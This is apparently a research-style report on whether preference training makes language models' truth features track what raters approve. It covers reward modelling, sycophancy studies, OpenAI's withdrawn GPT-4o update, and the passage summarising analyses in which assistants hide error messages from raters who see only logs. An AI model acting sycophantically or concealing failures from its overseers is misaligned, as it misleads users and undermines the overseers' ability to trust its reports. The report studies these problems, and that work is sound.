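# Does preference training make a language model's truth features track what raters approve?

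## The question, and what a reader needs to know to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To turn one into a chat assistant, companies train it further on human judgements. People called raters compare answers, and the training makes answers like the ones they prefer more likely. This step, called preference training, ties the model's answers to what raters believe or find convincing. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside language models that they can use to tell whether a statement is true. If raters sometimes approve falsehoods, preference training might change a pattern that tracked truth into one that tracks what raters approve.

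### A false answer that most people believe

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. One panel consisted of 33 people from MIT, so general ignorance is a poor explanation. The researchers suggest that most respondents remember Philadelphia as a large, historic city in Pennsylvania and conclude that it must be the capital, while the minority probably also know the name Harrisburg. Both groups were about equally confident. A majority of the MIT panel answered correctly about Columbia, South Carolina, where a rule of thumb like "the big city is the capital" happens to give the right answer.

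Suppose people like these become raters, and a model asked for the capital of Pennsylvania gives them two answers to compare, "Philadelphia" and "Harrisburg". If they judge by what they believe, without looking anything up, they will prefer "Philadelphia" in most comparisons. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the false answer instead of the true one.

Hiring more raters does not help. Collecting ratings from many people amounts to averaging their preferences, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out, and the average here is wrong. A small calculation in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) shows how sensible people can form a wrong majority. Suppose a clue reaches 80% of people if "yes" is the right answer and 70% if it is the wrong one. Someone who starts at even odds and receives the clue should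 put the chance of yes at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%, and vote yes. But if yes is wrong, 70% of people still receive the clue and vote yes, so a larger panel only makes a wrong majority more likely.

Raters can check facts, and an answer often comes with an explanation, which may correct a rater's error or cause one. Approval therefore depends on more than what raters already believe. In this report, a claim is "acceptable" if raters would believe it or find it convincing enough to approve.

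### How a model gets from text to answers

In pretraining, a model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more probable. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

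Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. Developers train the model to imitate example dialogues, which gives it the format and manner of an assistant. Nobody compares answers at this stage.

In preference training, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and raters choose the better answer in each pair. Developers ask for comparisons rather than grades because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the same person may grade the same response differently depending on their mood. Because people are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that training requires, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the favoured answer in each pair the higher score. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting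 too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and it adjusts most on the pairs that the model currently ranks most wrongly. The signal still comes from raters, so the Philadelphia case applies to DPO unchanged.

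Rafailov and colleagues write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. Preference training is meant to select the good behaviour from the wide range that pretraining has made available. That seems right for errors that raters recognise. But if raters share the misconception, as in the example of the capital of Pennsylvania, training would favour the false answer.

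### Features, probes and readout

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers at every word. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A feature is a pattern or direction in this activity that varies with some property of the text. A truth feature is one that an observer can use to tell whether a statement is true, at least on the statements tested. The term applies whatever role the feature plays in the model.

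Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for truth features using simple true and false statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". When they plotted the internal activity of LLaMA-2, a family of open models, the true statements fell on one side and the false ones on the other. To find a direction that separates them, one can subtract the average activity for the false statements from the average for the true ones. A simple classifier can then sort a new statement by how far its activity lies along that direction. Researchers call this kind of classifier a probe, and this one is a linear probe because it relies on a straight direction.

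A probe that works shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, Marks and Tegmark took the direction they had found on city statements and their negations and added it to the activity of a 13-billion-parameter model while it processed false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On average, this closed 85% of the gap between the model's TRUE-or-FALSE answers for false statements and those for true ones. Subtracting the direction while the model processed true statements closed 97% of the gap the other way. A direction found on geography thus changed answers about vocabulary, which is fairly good evidence that later processing uses it.

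*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one mechanism by which a network that only predicts text could develop a truth feature. True statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so a model that separates the two predicts the following words better. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts, and only much later came to divide true from false along a line.

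The readout is the step from internal activity to answer, and it can fail even when the information is intact. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six base models negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and asked whether each was true or false. Laubrock measured how well true statements were separated from false ones, on a scale where 0 is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative score means that false statements ranked above true ones. Probes reached the maximum in all six models, but the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus scored only 0.80 and −0.88. Both models answered "False" to nearly everything. After supervised fine-tuning, their answers scored 3.36 and 4.54. The base models already had the information they needed to answer correctly, and fine-tuning changed whether it reached the answer.

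### Three yardsticks for an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures of an answer. The first is whether the answer is correct. Establishing this can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The second is whether a rater approves the answer, which is a cheaper substitute for correctness. The rater is typically one person with limited time, who may miss subtle errors or be swayed by an assertive tone. The third is the reward used in training, usually the reward model's score, which is a cheaper substitute for the rater's approval.

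Their programming experiment illustrates the differences. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests written for the problem, 34 on average. The human evaluators, students with programming experience, had ten minutes per program, and in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each. Training imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. A program that worked on small inputs but failed on large ones would therefore be incorrect, but it would earn the reward and probably satisfy the student.

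Some gaps between reward, approval and correctness are easier to notice than others. Wen and colleagues recall an earlier summarization system that scored well on an automatic measure although its summaries were barely readable. Any reader could see that reward and approval differed. When approval differs from correctness, the raters themselves are mistaken, and their ratings don't reveal the error. Re-functioning, the change from tracking truth to tracking acceptability, would result from this less visible gap.

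### Where truth and belief come apart

Statements fall into four groups, according to whether they are true and whether most raters believe them.

| | Most raters believe it | Most raters disbelieve it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The longest bone in the human body is the femur. | Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. |
| **False** | Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. | The city of Chicago is in Canada. |

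Three of the examples come from Prelec and colleagues. In online pilot tests, 90% of respondents answered the femur item correctly, but only 30% got the Mozambique item right. The Chicago statement comes from Marks and Tegmark. Nobody polled people on it, though it is hard to imagine a panel of raters accepting it.

For the statements about the femur and Chicago, what raters believe matches the truth. Rewarding what they believe therefore also rewards the truth, and a feature that tracks truth will look exactly like one that tracks belief. Truth and belief differ for the statements about Mozambique and Philadelphia. A feature that tracks truth should group the four statements by row, with Mozambique next to the femur, while a feature that tracks acceptability should group them by column, with Philadelphia next to the femur.

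Most of the statements researchers use to train and test probes resemble the examples about the femur and Chicago. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a usable test set needs such well-settled, unambiguous claims, but that on these claims truth coincides with properties like "true and believed by most Westerners". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own results cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

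Preference training can shift a feature from tracking truth to tracking acceptability only if the feature tracked truth in the base model. A base model learns from human text, so it may have learned popular errors along with the facts. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested base models on questions about capitals where the largest city is a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for Illinois. They estimated which answer each layer favoured. The small GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, OLMo-2 13B favoured it in the middle layers and the capital in later ones, and the very large Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. These results don't isolate a truth feature, but they suggest that on questions of this kind a small base model may have little truth-tracking to lose, while a large one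 could have a good deal.

### Three kinds of change

"Preference training makes the model track approval" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Preference training may change a model's answers. For example, when asked for the capital of Pennsylvania, a model might answer "Harrisburg" before training and "Philadelphia" afterwards. The outputs show this change but not its cause. An internal feature might still mark the Harrisburg statement as true, while training has changed how the network turns its internal features into an answer, so that it outputs the popular one.

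Training may change what a feature responds to. Researchers test this by running the same statements through the model before and after training and comparing the internal activity. In an example from Laubrock, a probe trained on plain city statements sorted negated ones the wrong way round in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, as if it registered only whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe built in the same way sorted them correctly, well in Apertus and modestly in OLMo 2. But probes trained on the negated statements had already scored the maximum before fine-tuning, so whether "the truth feature" changed depends on which direction in the activity one means. The change in the first kind of probe was towards truth, and it came from training by imitation, which involved no raters.

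Finally, a feature's function may change, meaning what it is supposed to do as opposed to what it merely does. On the main view of functions, this is the effect for which the feature was selected or kept. A feature's function determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose a feature marks the false sentence "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" as true. It has made a mistake if its function is to track truth, but it is working properly if its function is to track acceptability. The possibility of error also matters for whether a model represents a property at all. Harding proposed three conditions for this in 2023, which Herrmann and Levinstein discuss: the activity must carry information about the property, the model must use it in the right way, and it must be able to misrepresent.

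A feature's function (what training kept it for) and its response (which statements activate it) can vary independently. If the raters were right about every statement in the training data, a feature might respond as it did before, even though training now kept it because it tracked their approval. Conversely, training might damage a feature so that it responds to the wrong statements without giving it a new function. The question is whether preference training takes features that had the function of tracking truth and gives them the function of tracking acceptability. Measurements of a model's answers and internal activity can help answer this only when combined with an account of why training kept the feature. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the truth direction is highly similar in base models and their further-trained versions. This is good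 evidence about response to simple, uncontroversial statements, but it doesn't establish whether the function changed.

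## How raters' judgements become pressure on a model's answers

### From choices to a reward

A rater who compares two answers reports only which one is better. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and developers usually get one from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives every answer a reward r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

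P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 0.5 has about a 62% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. The formula can also be used to infer rewards from raters' choices, because the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other.

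Developers train the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability that the model's scores give to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong change it most.

This calculation does not include whether an answer is true. It depends only on the differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all of them changes neither the predicted choices nor, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, the model that training produces. No particular score therefore means "true", and if raters see two false answers, the one they find more plausible gets the higher reward.

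The model also receives one reward for the whole answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model word by word towards an example. If an answer has nine accurate sentences and one false one, a rater who likes it overall also rewards the false sentence.

### From the reward to new answers

In the next step, training uses the reward to change the language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

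average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. A larger β weakens the penalty on distance, so β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. (Rafailov and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse quantity.) The starting model is normally the supervised fine-tuned one, although the formulas often label it "base".

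If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best solution would be

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here Z is the sum of starting probability × exp(β × reward) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training reweights answers the model could already give, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

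For any two answers, Z cancels, and training multiplies the odds between them by exp(β × reward gap). The reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so a β of 1 multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds, and a β of 2 multiplies them by the square of the raters' odds. A large β can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose raters prefer one answer in 62% of comparisons, and the starting model gives both equally often. After training, the model will give the preferred answer 62% of the time with a β of 1, and 92% of the time with a β of 5.

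DPO trains a model toward the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by substituting that solution into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z cancels and only the model's own probabilities remain.

Only part of a current assistant's training works like this. Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check supplies the reward. The reweighting formula also applies to verifiable rewards, but these depend on whether the answer passes the check, not on what a rater would think of it. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. If that is right, most of the pressure is on how answers are written, and pressure on their factual content accompanies it.

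### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues use the solution to work out which behaviours training will increase. Let g be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let w be the answer's weight, exp(β × reward). After training, the average of g is avg(g × w) / avg(w), where both averages run over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting average of g gives

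change in the behaviour = Cov(g, w) / avg(w)

The covariance, Cov(g, w), is avg(g × w) − avg(g) × avg(w). It is positive if answers that show the behaviour have a higher average weight than the others. Since avg(w) is always positive, a behaviour grows exactly when its covariance with the exponentiated reward is positive under the starting model. This holds for any behaviour, such as using lists, hedging or repeating a popular error. It follows algebraically from the ideal solution, so experiments are needed only to find out which behaviours real reward models favour and how closely real training approaches that solution.

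The behaviour that interests Shapira and colleagues is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Pennsylvania and adds that it must be Philadelphia. The starting model agrees with probability 0.30 and corrects the user with probability 0.70. Agreement has a reward of 1.0 and correction a reward of 0.5, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement in 62% of comparisons. With a β of 2, the weights are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72, and the new probability of agreement is

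(0.30 × 7.39) / (0.30 × 7.39 + 0.70 × 2.72) = 0.54

The model now agrees more than half the time. If its probability of agreeing had started at 0.01, the same rewards would have raised it only to about 0.03. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability. This product is 0.21 when p is 0.30 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01.

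| Starting probability of agreement | Probability after training with β = 2 | β needed to reach 0.50 | Pairs of sampled answers with one of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 42% |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 9.2 | 2% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when a model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. This is right in absolute terms. As the last column of the table shows, a model that almost always corrects the user also rarely produces a pair in which raters could choose agreement, so the data contain little information about that choice. But training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72 in every row. A model that used to agree once in a hundred times now does so nearly three times as often, and enough pressure would overcome even this degree of confidence.

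For a real model, the relevant confidence is its confidence on the prompt as the user wrote it. A model that answers "Harrisburg" 99% of the time to a neutral question may give that answer less often when the user has just said "Philadelphia". The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. If it learns to agree with users on questions where it is uncertain, it may also start agreeing with them on questions where it was confident.

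Most tests of truth features use uncontroversial statements, about which a large model has little uncertainty. The formula predicts little direct pressure on such statements. If a truth feature looks the same on them before and after training, that is weak evidence about whether it changed on statements where the model was uncertain.

Weak pressure favours whichever group of answers has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few very high rewards can decide the outcome, because the exponential magnifies them. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while corrections have a reward of 0 except for one in a hundred, which has a reward of 10. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.1, and at a β of 0.1 it becomes more common. At a β of 1, the average weights are about 2.7 for agreement and 221 for correction, so agreement becomes less common. The rare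 high-reward answers in this example are true, but a rare falsehood that raters found exceptionally convincing would gain in the same way.

### How a leaning among raters enters the reward

The reward gap between agreement and correction has to come from comparisons in which raters see one answer of each kind. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, this average is positive exactly when agreement has the higher average reward. If the formula fits imperfectly, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

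Agreement can win most comparisons against correction and still get a lower average reward, because strong rejection of a few blatant falsehoods can outweigh mild approval of many plausible ones. Suppose raters choose nine in ten agreeing answers over a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so poor that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons. However, its average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward.

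Raters might favour answers that agree with the user for two reasons. They may prefer an answer that is supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and approve the answer because they think it is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but doing so would be useful because only the second reason involves a mistake about the facts.

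They tested whether existing reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took questions from collections such as TriviaQA, a trivia set, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Some prompts included a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" on whether muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. They generated 128 answers to each prompt, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate, and scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

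Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correction had the higher reward on the rest. The split was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better at favouring correction. This is evidence that the reward pushes a model away from false agreement on most prompts but towards it on a large minority.

The researchers then applied pressure using best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A result like this was to be expected, since the same reward model did the measuring and the picking, but it also showed that a preference measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another's. The researchers also compared a version of the open model Llama 3 after supervised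 fine-tuning with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning as well, and the second was more sycophantic.

The size of the tilt is less certain than its existence. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also do not fit the definition well. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, which is not really a false belief.

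The same mathematics suggests correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with false beliefs. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the gap and leave agreement at 0.30. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind stops the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained model. But the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and training could exploit the detector's errors just as it exploits the raters' errors.

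### Errors that the reward model adds

Some of the pressure on answers comes from reward models rather than raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each trait, people compared 100 pairs of rewritten and plainer answers, with three judgements per pair, and four reward models scored the same pairs. Averaged over the traits, people mildly disliked answers with more of the trait (the correlation with winning was −0.12), while the reward models tended to score them higher (+0.36).

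A likely source is a modest imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn from this to reward jargon even where people would find it annoying. Training a language model on that reward would push it to use more jargon without making its answers truer or more acceptable to raters.

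Flattery was partly an exception, because the reward models chose flattering answers about as often overall as people did. But three commercial language models acting as judges chose them in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. Shapira and colleagues think their own results support replacing raters with explicit rules or feedback from models. The flattery figures suggest that using a model as a judge could make the problem worse, although the pairs concerned opinions and tone rather than false statements of fact.

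### What raters reward when they cannot check

Raters' mistakes create pressure towards falsehood only when they consistently favour false answers, which can then earn the higher reward. Suppose 90% of attentive raters would choose the true answer, but one choice in five is a random slip that reverses the rater's judgement. The true answer still wins 74% of comparisons. The reward gap shrinks by about half but still favours the true answer, and more data makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

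Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly by language models, and asked other crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most. Factual errors lowered them much less, perhaps because they take more effort to notice than a refusal.

The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a subset of the answers for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68, but this alone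 does not show that tone raises ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The missed errors are harder to explain that way. One weakness is that the researchers who served as the expert standard also held the hypothesis being tested.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed comparisons of medical answers by clinicians, who also rated each answer's accuracy. In about 5,200 comparisons with complete ratings, clinicians preferred the answer they rated more accurate in 61% of cases and rated the two answers equally accurate in 37%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor stand-in for clinical safety, but the clinicians preferred an answer they rated less accurate in only 2.1% of cases.

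The study cannot show how often the clinicians were wrong. An error that a clinician overlooks lowers neither the accuracy rating nor the clinician's preference for the answer. The data therefore compare what clinicians preferred with what they believed was accurate, and the two agree fairly well. For raters like these, the gap between approval and truth would come mainly from errors they don't notice and from the many ties on accuracy, where something else has to decide the preference.

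Length, clarity and completeness are candidates, since together they predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551, where 0 means no better than chance). All the features combined scored 0.731, so the two groups overlap a good deal. The study classes clarity and completeness as surface features, but they are also real merits. Length is more suspicious, because winning answers tended to be longer, yet 50% of long answers failed on accuracy, against 24% of short ones. Harder cases probably call for longer answers, which would explain some of that difference.

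Estimates of the length effect vary with the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that raters tend to pick the longer answer across several ways of collecting preferences. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers were longer by fewer than three words on average. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports that two methods of removing the length effect made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall, and that failures more than doubled on prompts where raters actually wanted the longer answer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer and more confident answers may win there even when they contain no better information, but it does not measure whether they do.

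Time limits probably strengthen all these tendencies. Raters as rushed as the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues can reward little beyond how correct an answer looks.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may never see the relevant facts, in which case more time would not help. When an assistant searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the rater may see only its final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models this situation mathematically. In the model, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the observations by how good that would be on average. Standard preference training treats the rating as a judgement of what actually happened, so it rewards the assistant for how good its work looks.

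In the paper's main example, an assistant is installing software and the rater reads only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never attempted it. Suppose a failure is worth −5 to the rater, no attempt is worth 0, and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 30%. The rater then values the silent log at −1.5 and a log with an honest error message at −5. Unless the rater strongly suspects that a silent log hides a failure, training will favour hiding the errors.

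A rater's suspicion can also lead to worse work. In a second example, the default log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the rater would rather not read a long one. But a rater who distrusts an empty log will reward the assistant for printing pages of detail. Lang and colleagues call the failure in the first example deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates the assistant more than before, making the work look better. They call the second overjustification, in which the assistant avoids being underestimated but does worse work. Suppose events fully determine what the rater sees, and training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't. They prove that this behaviour must show at least one of the two failures compared with the best behaviour. The result extends to DPO.

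The proof assumes that raters choose according to their beliefs, with some random noise, so it does not depend on raters being foolish or careless. Lang and colleagues regard this assumption as optimistic. In small simulations with artificial raters, behaviour switched between honest and deceptive at the predicted level of suspicion. The simulations did not include a language model, so they confirm the reasoning but do not measure how common the problem is.

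*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the analysis to raters who see everything but misunderstand some of it. In one example, a rater reads several pieces of code in full but overlooks a security vulnerability in the only piece that has one. The ratings would be the same whether the rater hated vulnerabilities or loved them. A method that tries to infer the rater's values from these ratings could therefore reward vulnerabilities, and more ratings of the same code would not correct this.

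The example has a solution, but it requires knowing a lot about the rater. If the rater also sees code with a noticeable vulnerability, and the developers know what the rater believes about every piece of code, they can infer that the rater dislikes vulnerabilities. They can then apply that preference to the code whose vulnerability the rater missed. Similarly, raters who approve "Philadelphia" as the capital of Pennsylvania because they believe it is correct are expressing a preference for true answers. Developers who knew about the mistaken belief could count the approval in favour of truth, but standard preference training has no access to the belief, so it counts the approval in favour of "Philadelphia".

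## Sycophancy as evidence that agreement is rewarded

If preference training rewards answers that people already believe, trained models should agree with users more often than the facts justify. Researchers have found a lot of this agreement since 2022, but it is harder to establish how much of it comes from preference training and whether it is evidence about truth features.

### Early tests

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested whether models repeat a user's opinions in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. A user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language-processing research, then asks which of two positions the model supports. Larger models agreed with the user more. However, large models already did this after pretraining alone, and RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues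 (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) also used questions with right answers. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2. When users attributed famous poems to the wrong poet, the assistants often used the wrong poet's name in their analysis, although they could name the real poet when asked.

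These tests show what finished assistants do, but not which stage of training is responsible. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined what raters had rewarded.

### What raters and reward models choose

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. From these labels, a statistical model predicted the raters' choices correctly about 71% of the time, roughly as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of being chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

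A second experiment used 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. The agreeing answers were polished, because a reward model had selected each one from 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model scored them higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that it rewards agreement itself, since the correction offered no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

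Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answer did not flatter them. Those who chose it probably found it convincing or already believed it. Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons for favouring agreement, and this result points to a mistake about the facts rather than a preference for support.

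Using the same reward model to select answers or train a model had mixed effects. When it picked the best of up to 32 answers, models repeated users' errors less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model's feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and it corrected misattributed poems less often. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model strongly opposed to sycophancy would have removed it, which is a weaker claim than saying that the reward model created it.

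Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries.

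Raters often favoured agreement most where it was appropriate. When the user made a valid factual claim, they favoured agreement by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, they favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favoured disagreement by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Unjustified agreement is therefore rewarded in only some of the data.

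Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn to agree with users who are wrong even if raters make no mistakes. If most users in the data are right, raters who choose correctly will reward agreement most of the time, and the model may learn to agree in general.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

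OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and most automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the update.

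This is good evidence that rewarding users' approval can make a model more sycophantic, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to find the cause. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, so the effect of the reward isn't isolated. OpenAI also describes one reward restraining the behaviour while another encouraged it, so "preference training causes sycophancy" is too simple even in this case. Most of what OpenAI describes is flattery and emotional validation, which can do harm without the model stating anything false.

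Users may like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make economic and social decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points, and participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Training on ratings like theirs would discourage extreme sycophancy, but would not necessarily reduce sycophancy below the ordinary chatbot's level.

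### Sycophancy in recent models

Simple tests no longer detect much sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four recent models showed none in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method. The question set was small, but Claude 1.3 would probably have shown sycophancy on it.

Longer conversations give a very different result. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never concedes, makes a new argument each turn and chooses from 24 tactics, most of them fallacies. They counted it as a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false belief or stereotype as a general truth.

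| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

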